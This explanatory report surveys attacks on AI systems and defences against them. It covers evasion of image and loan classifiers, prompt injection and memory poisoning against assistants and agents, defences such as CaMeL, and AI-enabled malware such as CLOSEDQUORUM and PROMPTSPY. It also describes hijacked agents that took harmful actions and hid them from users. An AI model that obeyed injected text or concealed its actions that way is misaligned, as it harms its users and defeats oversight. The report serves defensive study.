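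Such attacks succeed much less often against commercial products than against laboratory models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models, without special access. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a speed limit from the car. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack tested, 28 had no effect, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. However, the attacks worked every time against certain functions.

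Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a design feature of the cars, which remember a detected sign until they have passed it. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it. If it does so with 90% probability at each of 20 independent moments, the sign stays hidden throughout only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because one false detection is enough. Success against a model can therefore be a poor predictor of success against the system around it, and a feature that blocks one attack may make another easier.

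### Why loan records and files leave less room

An attacker can slightly change any pixel in an image and still have a valid image, but the values in a loan record have to follow rules. The monthly instalment has to match the amount, the interest rate and the term, and a card cannot be part Visa and part Mastercard. The lender's software can reject an impossible record before the model scores it, and the applicant cannot change some fields, such as the credit bureau's records. Program files have similar limits, since malware has to keep working after its author alters it.

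Whether these limits protect a model depends on how the attacker searches. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary gradient attack on a neural network that predicts defaults on loans from the platform Lending Club. After they discarded every altered record that broke the rules, an average of only 3.7 records with a changed prediction remained, from a test set of about 27,000. They then built the rules into the attack by recalculating the instalment after each step and changing only fields that a borrower controls. With the same limit on the size of the changes, this attack produced 2,832.3 valid records with a changed prediction.

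Online card payments gave the opposite result. An attack that respected the format of the records changed 93.7 predictions on average, but only 4.3 when Zeng and colleagues restricted it to fields that a payer can influence. That model relied mostly on fields outside the payer's control. This is a reason for the lender to get an applicant's income directly from the employer or bank, which makes the scan much less important.

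The size of the effect also varies between studies of similar data. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used Lending Club loans too, but let the attacker change only income, debts, credit use, the purpose of the loan and the postal code. The attack lowered logistic regression's AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default, from 0.904 to 0.862, and the model predicted about 7% fewer defaults. That is a moderate loss, though some of the loans no longer predicted to default would never be repaid. Zeng and colleagues' borrowers could also change the amount and term of the loan, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Neither study estimates what the changes would cost in money, so neither shows which attacks would be profitable.

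### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on attacks. Instead of minimising the loss on past cases as they stand, adversarial training solves

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where Δ is the set of changes that the defender expects an attacker to make, such as all changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. For each training example, the inner part finds the allowed change that makes the model's error largest. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that even this worst-case error is small on average. In practice, the training software runs a gradient attack on each batch of examples, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the altered versions.

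The method requires a lot of computation, because a ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network to every training step. The network can also become less robust late in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy under attack peaked just after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then fell significantly as training continued. A developer who watches only the training error would miss this decline.

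Adversarial training helps on financial data, at least against the attack the developer anticipated. Zeng and colleagues report results as PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks bad loans above good ones. A fifth of their Lending Club loans had defaulted, so a random ordering would score about 0.2. The undefended network scored 0.308 on clean records and 0.105 under attack, which is worse than random. With adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under attack. A simpler defence, which clipped unusually large or small values, made no difference.

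In Niewzwaag and colleagues' tests, protection carried over between two gradient attacks but only weakly to crude corruption, in which some values jump to their minimum or maximum. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results. The adversarially trained neural network's scores are a reason for caution, because its AUC was higher on attacked records (0.952 to 0.959) than the ordinary network's was on clean ones (0.903), and an attack should not make defaults easier to spot. Most likely, the attack left a recognisable trace in the records and the network learned to detect it. An attacker who knew this would try to avoid leaving the trace.

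### What the best defended models achieve

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended image classifiers under the same set of strong attacks. Its busiest track uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets attackers change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on this track classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, but attacks of this strength typically reduce the accuracy of undefended models to almost zero.

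The defended model is therefore about six percentage points less accurate on clean images. It misclassifies 6.4% of them instead of 0.5%, or about 13 times as many. If those rates held for pay slips, the lender would misjudge 640 of every 10,000 unaltered scans instead of 50. Part of the gap comes from the type of network rather than the defence. Across all 98 models on the track, Bunzel finds an average gap of 12.0 points to the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points to ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

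The 75.28% is also an average over the benchmark's images, whereas a forger chooses their own. If the checker fails on a quarter of forged slips, and each failure is independent, a forger who prepares five different slips has a 76% chance of getting at least one through. Real forgers also do not have to stay within the 3% limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) measures change in three ways because a model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail under large changes to a few.

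### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a better attack will fail. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof by having one model classify many noisy copies of the same input, then taking a vote among the results, much like the vote used against poisoning.

The checker makes thousands of copies of the scan and adds random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel. It classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. No change to the scan smaller than

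R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula comes from the worst effect a change of a given size can have. If the attacker moves the scan by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps heavily with the old one. The leading answer keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s), and the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/s). These two bounds are equal when d = R.

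Suppose s = 0.5 and the checker calls 90% of the copies forged and 10% genuine. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. The attack on the 1,000-pixel pay slip changed every pixel by 0.05, a distance of √(1,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.58, so the certificate does not cover it. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly allows a change of only about 0.02 per pixel. More noise would increase s but make the digits harder to read, which would lower pA.

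Like the certificate against poisoning, this one covers every attack within the radius but does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Rotating or cropping the scan can move it far outside the radius but leave it legible. The checker must estimate pA and pB from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and every decision takes thousands of predictions. Formal verification, which proves properties of a network by analysing its calculations, avoids the sampling but is too slow for large networks.

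### Why published defences failed

Most proposed defences against evasion looked effective in the papers that introduced them but failed soon afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues list several examples. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences with attacks tailored to each.

A common reason defences failed was that they hid the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, the lender might round every pixel to the nearest of ten shades before the checker processes the scan. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack has nothing to follow. The defender runs that attack, sees it fail and reports that the model is robust. But an adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation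 when computing the gradient, follow that gradient, and submit a scan that still fools the checker after real rounding. Other attackers use queries or a substitute model and never need the defended model's gradient.

The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears in Jev, a commercial language model from TypeSafe. Jev answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each allowed answer. Developers use it to route messages, filter content and check whether AI agents are behaving safely. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried well-known attack phrases, none of which changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests.

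Liu and colleagues then wrote a search that adapts to Jev's responses. It adds a short string of words to the end of a text, makes dozens of variants by swapping, inserting and deleting words, keeps the ones that move the probabilities furthest, and repeats. The strings never name the subject of the question, so the right answer stays the same. The search flipped 58 of 180 confident decisions, and 2,000 queries took about two minutes. Strings optimised on ten documents also flipped 43% of documents that were not used in the search. One string flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, which were used with different questions. Someone could therefore use their own account to develop an attack, then use it against another company's application without sending that application any test queries.

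A buyer who saw only the first experiment would have concluded that Jev was secure. Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide to security. Birur and colleagues found that models with almost the same accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points in how often attacks succeeded.

### Whether real attackers need gradients

Some security researchers think this line of work has attracted too much attention. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points to a "striking absence" of documented cases of criminals causing harm with gradient-based adversarial examples, after more than a decade of research. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, on the grounds that outsiders can't see the models' gradients or query them freely, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model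 are easier.

Known incidents mostly support this view. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others, mainly to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

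That last sample is biased, though, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack tends to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, as the 2014 results showed, so such a page would never have reached the analysts. A lender can miss evasion among its bad loans in the same way. The lack of documented cases is evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare, but it would be stronger evidence if victims could recognise these attacks.

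An attacker without gradients is not limited to wigs and blurring. Liu and colleagues needed only random word edits and the probabilities that every customer receives. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the gradient step in its method with random trial and error. Gradients mainly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, and an attacker can easily make more queries if the system answers quickly and lets anyone query it without limit.

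For most organisations, the objection is right about where to start. A lender whose checker accepts a blurred or cropped forgery gains little from adversarial training against gradient attacks, especially since Niewzwaag and colleagues found that such training carries over poorly to cruder changes. The lender should test crude edits first and limit repeated attempts. Adaptive tests matter more when anyone can query the model in bulk, or when it shares its foundations with a public model, because an attacker can then work out the altered input before sending the first real application.

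## Influence: steering a decision through what the system reads

Unlike evasion, influence works through the content of the inputs. Its oldest form requires only that people know something about a scoring rule and have a reason to score well, so it doesn't need a language model.

### Gaming by the people being scored

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected students by the number of books their parents owned, families would soon buy books they never opened to get their children in. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming and model it as a two-player game.

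The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule f. A person with true features x can then present different features y, at a cost c(x, y). They choose the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), so they change their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The best rule for the decision-maker is the one for which f(y) most often matches h(x), the right answer for the person's original features.

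Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. One applicant's true score is 54, approval is worth $100 to them, and each extra point costs $15 to fake. The calculation is the same whether they use influence, such as inventing a side income on the form, evasion, such as shifting purchases between cards, or both. Faking six points costs $90, so the applicant cheats and comes out $10 ahead. If the lender raises the cutoff to 61, the applicant needs seven points, which cost $105, so they don't cheat. But the new cutoff also rejects an honest applicant whose score is 60.

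An applicant whose true score is 55 can still get through, because they need only six more points. Since nobody finds it worthwhile to fake more than six, the lender can keep out everyone below 60 by setting the cutoff at 66. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 65 can then get a loan only by faking between one and six points. In the model, they all do, and the result counts as perfect accuracy. In practice, some would refuse to lie, and the lender would turn them away.

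The lender can also make faking more expensive, for instance by getting income figures directly from employers. To keep the cutoff at 60 and deter even an applicant at 59, the lender would have to make faking a single point cost more than 100. Keeping the rule secret is less reliable because, as Hardt and colleagues note, information leaks and outsiders can learn a lot from past decisions.

A fixed price per point is a simple example of what they call a separable cost, c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where one term depends only on where a person ends up and the other only on where they started. For costs like these, they give an efficient method that learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. On review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough. For costs in general, they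 prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is computationally hard to find a rule that no small adjustment would improve. A lender with complicated inputs will therefore have to settle for an imperfect rule and keep adjusting it.

### Why a language model follows text it was only meant to read

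A conventional database can receive a command and its data through separate channels, so a command that a customer types into the surname field won't run. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page it is supposed to summarise as one sequence of tokens, and it computes each word of its answer from the whole sequence.

Developers put markers between the parts and train models to weight them differently. But this weighting is learned, and nothing in the computation prevents a sentence on the web page from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. The model also can't skip the page's content, because it has to process that content to summarise it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies this lack of separation as a key cause of indirect prompt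 injection.

### Hidden text for reviewers, recruiters and shopping agents

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Some of the hidden prompts asked for a positive review, while others laid out a detailed framework for the evaluation. Researchers can add such text for the review and delete it before publication, so many more manuscripts may have contained it. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, demonstrated that hidden text in an uploaded document can manipulate the review a model writes, but this is not evidence that any of the 18 manuscripts got a better review.

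Publishers disagree about whether reviewers should use AI. Elsevier prohibits it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

Job applicants have put similar requests in their CVs. Unit 42 also found a personal website with invisible text telling AI screeners to label the site's owner extremely qualified. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported what it believes is the first real attempt to get past AI-based advertisement review. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments, and its hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Another page was designed to make shopping agents buy a pair of running shoes, and others to make agents donate money or send $5,000 to the attacker.

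These are all attempts, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an advertisement checker in actual use. In its data, the most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce something irrelevant, such as a recipe. Attempts to get past AI content moderation made up 9.5%.

Google and the security company Forcepoint also searched the public web for injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google, which scans two to three billion pages a month, saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

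*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often injections succeed. When smaller models received real web pages as plain text, they followed the embedded instructions up to 8% of the time. They did so less often when the input preserved the page's structure, which partly indicates the role of each piece of text. Many of these injections are crude, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

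### Planting sources and memories

An attacker who can't address the system directly may be able to plant something in a source the system will search later. Retrieval systems usually fetch the few documents that most closely resemble the question. If the lender's assistant searches for whether a bakery is solvent and reads the five closest matches, a planted document only has to rank among those five. A collection of ten million documents offers little more protection than one of ten thousand if hardly any documents in either mention the bakery.

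*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsified data agents relied on while doing simulated tasks in email, chat, cloud storage, banking and travel planning. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

Many assistants also store facts about their users from one conversation to the next. In *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, Microsoft (2026) describes companies that exploit this through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button.

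Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one. Microsoft counted attempts and notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

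This technique gets around defences that treat outside text as suspect, because the assistant receives the company's words as the user's own request. Microsoft advises checking where such links lead, and looking through the assistant's saved memories and deleting any that seem wrong. It also warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

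### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Many businesses already tailor their websites to search engines, and the makers of the memory buttons market them as a similar practice, a "growth hack" for language models. Microsoft compares the buttons to adware because their effects persist and keep promoting a brand without the user's informed consent.

Some people defend hidden prompts in manuscripts as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defence because the prompts consistently served their authors' interests. An author who only wanted to expose these reviewers could have told the AI to include an unusual word in the review instead of recommending acceptance.

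Hardt and colleagues instead judge gaming by its harm to accuracy. Their definition covers only methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules", so the parents with unread books have done nothing wrong, but the number of books no longer predicts anything. By this standard, an applicant who pays off a debt before applying has improved their score legitimately if they have become a safer borrower, while one who moves the debt to a relative's name for a month has not.

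Website owners have their own interests, and Khodayari describes growing tension between sites and the AI systems that consume them. Unit 42 puts text that merely keeps AI scrapers away in its lowest severity category. Its own report opens with a visible notice instructing AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report. Few people would call that notice an attack, even though it is an instruction to a machine embedded in a web page.

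Concealment is therefore a better sign of manipulation than the presence of an instruction. But it misses some manipulation, since 37.8% of the injections in Unit 42's data were in plain view and a false review is dishonest even when it is visible. It is more useful to ask whether the person relying on the decision would object if they saw how the text had affected it. A loan officer would object to hidden praise, and an assistant's user would probably object to the memory button. Ordinary marketing copy is harder to judge. People discount it when they can see that it is advertising, but they may not if an assistant repeats it as its own advice.

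### Marking, filtering and training

The simplest defence is to mark outside text and tell the model to treat it as data. Developers can also train models on an instruction hierarchy, so the developer's and user's instructions take priority over anything in a retrieved document. They can also add a detector, usually a separate model, that scans incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. All three leave the decision with a model that an attacker may be able to fool. As with evasion, adaptive attacks can get past defences of this kind, according to *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents.

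*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, shows two ways a fixed test can mislead a buyer. First, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any product added to that model would have looked excellent. Second, a detector called PIGuard stopped the fixed attack on every model, but the defences that appeared strongest also tended to reduce the number of ordinary tasks agents completed.

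False alarms probably explain some of that loss. If ten of a lender's 10,000 loan applications contain an injection, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will have to review about 100 harmless applications to find at most ten with injections.

A sanitiser rewrites incoming text to remove instructions instead of blocking it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that one sanitiser matched or beat more elaborate defences on a common benchmark, using about half as many input tokens as an undefended agent but 2.67 times as many output tokens. The paper's full title is a question about whether such filters are sufficient or the benchmarks are too weak, and *AutoDojo* gives reason to take the second explanation seriously.

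### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Another approach assumes the model will sometimes be fooled and limits the consequences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools or change the program.

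Suppose a loan officer asks an agent to look up an applicant's business and save a summary to the applicant's file. The planning model writes a program that fetches the business's website, has the quarantined model extract the company's age and revenue, and saves them. If the website contains an instruction for AI readers to email the applicant a copy of the file, the agent doesn't send it, because the program has no step that sends email.

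CaMeL also labels each value with its source and checks the labels before every action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. A sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email that leaks confidential data, whereas CaMeL can block that particular email based on where its contents came from.

In a rerun described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent built on the model MiMo-v2.5. But the checks also made the agent far less useful. *AutoDojo* likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models tested.

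*CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL on small language models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks got past it, but its agents completed about 29% of tasks while under attack. Three looser defences let through between 214 and 676 attacks, and their agents completed 35% to 41% of tasks. CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Small models are bad at both, so the two assessments may be compatible.

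CaMeL has a more basic limitation for decision systems, because it prevents untrusted text from choosing the action but not from supplying false values. The applicant's website can list ten years in business when the true figure is one, and the quarantined model will extract "ten". In the tests of falsified data, CaMeL's two-model design without source tracking reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%, and its normal settings reduced it only to 23.1%.

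A strict version, which also tracks indirect effects such as an untrusted value determining which branch of a program runs, reduced it to zero. If a lender used a policy this strict, its system could not base a loan approval on anything on the applicant's website, so there would be little point in reading the site. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar limit in agents that take payment instructions from a document. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, and the agent cannot determine from the number's origin whether it is the right account. Four independently built systems failed on essentially the same few cases.

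### How often attacks succeed now

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the contest in a paper with co-authors from several AI companies and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

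How often attacks succeed against a model depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of especially strong attacks, which beat the contest's best model in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed. The lower rate of 63% suggests that some situations resist attack however often someone tries, while others fail within a few attempts.

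Newer models do much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report results for newer models that Gray Swan published in December 2026.

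| Model | Results published | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December figures may not be strictly comparable, because the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions a version 2.0 of the benchmark. Even so, the gap within December's results is large enough to matter. The last two models have openly available weights, which makes them attractive to a lender that wants to keep applicants' data on its own servers. That lender would need much stronger protection around the model.

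Safeguards outside the model can help. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without such safeguards. With one layer that scans incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, though the true rate could still be around 2%. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, says in *FrontierBreach* that it has hijacked Gemini 4 Carbon during long business tasks.

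Buyers can't always get comparable figures. When VentureBeat compared companies' safety documents in May 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

A low success rate also offers less protection against attackers who can try many times. A loan applicant may get only one attempt, with a 0.2% chance of success. Someone who plants an injection on a web page that 10,000 agents read could expect about 20 successes at the same rate.

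### What a human reviewer can catch

Human approval, often recommended for important decisions, works only if the reviewer sees the right material. In Gray Swan's contest, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. A reviewer who read only the agents' own reports would have missed all 8,648 successful attacks.

A loan officer who reads the language model's summary of a website has the same problem, because an injection will have shaped the summary. Opening the website may not help if the injected text is invisible on screen. The officer needs the raw text that the model received and an independent source for the facts that matter, such as the company register for the firm's age.

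No lender can afford to check every application this way. A lender could instead score each one twice, with and without the material from the web, and send the officer only those where that material changes the outcome. The officer would check an applicant who scores 58 without the website and 63 with it, but not one who scores 75 without it, which is already enough to pass.

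## AI-enabled malware: how it uses a model and how common it is

The attacks described so far target AI systems. Criminals and government hackers also use AI models to attack ordinary computers, in three main ways. They can have a model write malware that then runs without contacting a model. They can build malware that queries a model while running on the victim's machine. Or they can keep the model on their own side and have it direct software agents that break in from outside, often with standard tools. Defenders have different options in each case. An AI company that closes an attacker's account can disable malware that depends on the account, but it can't recall code its model has already written.

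### Malware written with AI

Malware that a model wrote runs like any other malware. Examples include Slopoly, which gives attackers remote access to a computer, and VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux servers. Researchers rarely see malware being written, so they usually infer AI authorship from traces in the code.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes such traces in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of decoy code, which serves only to make the file look harmless. Comments in CANFAIL's source code label the unused blocks. An attacker would be unlikely to write such labels, so they probably asked a model for filler and left its explanations in. LONGSTREAM's decoy code checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. If the detector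 scanning such a file is a trained model, the decoy code could also help the malware evade it by adding features that harmless programs have.

Google's analysts also concluded with high confidence that a model had helped criminals find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a web-based administration tool. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step. Its code contained tutorial-style notes and a severity score that the model had made up. A malware author can delete such traces in minutes, so any count of AI-written malware is a minimum.

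A developer's speed is weaker evidence of AI assistance. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines FunkSec, a family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) that several research teams think a model partly wrote. Its developer compiled seven versions between 1 and 6 January 2025, which Unit 42 considers a sign of AI assistance. But a person could do this without AI by making a small change and recompiling each time.

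The malware author's skill still matters. According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, inexperienced people who use AI produce malware that does little and that they can hardly improve or update. Skilled attackers have used AI to build highly effective attack platforms and to find series of unknown flaws.

### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Some malware is incomplete until it runs on the victim's machine, when an AI model writes the missing part of the program. The malware file contains a prepared request and a key, which is a password for a model provider's programming interface. The malware sends the request over the internet and acts on the text the model returns.

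LAMEHUG, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls PROMPTSTEAL, was the first AI-enabled malware that Google saw in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, whose computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025. LAMEHUG poses as an image generator. In the background, it queries the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, probably using stolen API keys. The model returns Windows commands that collect details about the computer and copy documents into one folder. LAMEHUG runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attacker's server.

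The commands are routine, and the author could easily have written them into the program. Without them, the file contains no list of commands for a signature to match, and the wording can vary from one machine to the next. LAMEHUG still has to send what it steals to the attacker's server, which defenders can block as they would with any other malware.

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its source code so that old signatures no longer match. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. But in the copies that Google examined in 2025, the author had switched off some functions and limited the number of queries. The malware could not yet compromise a device, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

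PromptLock is ransomware that uses a model to write scripts that search, copy and encrypt files on Windows and Linux. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025. At the time, ESET had not seen PromptLock in an actual attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept, but did not know that the sample came from researchers at New York University. Google's 2025 report lists it as experimental. Researchers and criminals upload samples to the same public collections, and the file alone may not show who made it.

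PROMPTSPY, which ESET also discovered, runs on Android phones. It converts the screen's contents into structured text and sends this to Gemini along with a goal. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, with its coordinates, and the malware performs it. This method suits phones because menus differ between manufacturers, and a script with fixed coordinates would fail on many of them. At first researchers knew of only one goal, pinning the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that the goal is separate from the rest of the request, so the attackers could probably use the same mechanism for many other tasks. As of May 2026, Google had found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

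Criminals can also use models to decide which victims to focus on. In November 2026, Cisco Talos described VOLTA, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses models to profile victims and rank their most valuable assets.

### How CLOSEDQUORUM puts an attack to a vote

Most malware receives commands from a command-and-control server. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program designed to get them from a panel of commercial AI models instead. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, named it CLOSEDQUORUM and believes it is the first publicly documented Windows malware to choose its actions this way.

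Once installed, the program queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini in turn, and each model must choose the next action from the same menu. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* lists the options as stealing data, injecting code and setting up persistence (making the malware survive a restart). The models answer in a fixed format, so the program can count their answers as votes and select the action with the most.

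Suppose DeepSeek and Mistral choose persistence, while Qwen and Gemini choose theft. The program settles ties in favour of DeepSeek, then Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, so it would set up persistence. If theft had won, the program would have started built-in routines to collect browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login details held in Windows' memory. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, the program sends the stolen data, along with the models' choices and stated reasons, to the attacker's channel on the chat service Discord.

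The models write none of the malicious code in this design. With so few options, an ordinary script could run every routine in a fixed order, so the vote probably adds little. The panel is more useful as a backup in case a provider refuses the request or blocks the key. If each provider had an independent 50% chance of doing so, malware that relied on one model would fail half the time, while malware that could use any of the four would fail about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

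Nobody has reported CLOSEDQUORUM working against a live target. The copy that Talos analysed contained placeholder keys and a dummy Discord address, so Fetterman worked out how it operates by reading the code and never saw the whole process run. Copies from earlier in development show that the developer can insert keys when compiling the program. Talos therefore suspects that the developer plans to sell customised copies to other criminals. It also linked the developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums.

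### Agents that carry out an intrusion

An attacker who directs AI agents from outside may need very little custom malware. The agents can log in with stolen passwords, exploit unpatched systems, and have a model write small single-use programs.

The best-known example is ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to break in and find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator enters a target and an objective, and ARTEX splits the objective into tasks for specialised agents. One agent might scan the target while another tests ways to exploit what the scan finds. The results determine the next tasks, and the operator can follow progress on a dashboard and step in. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

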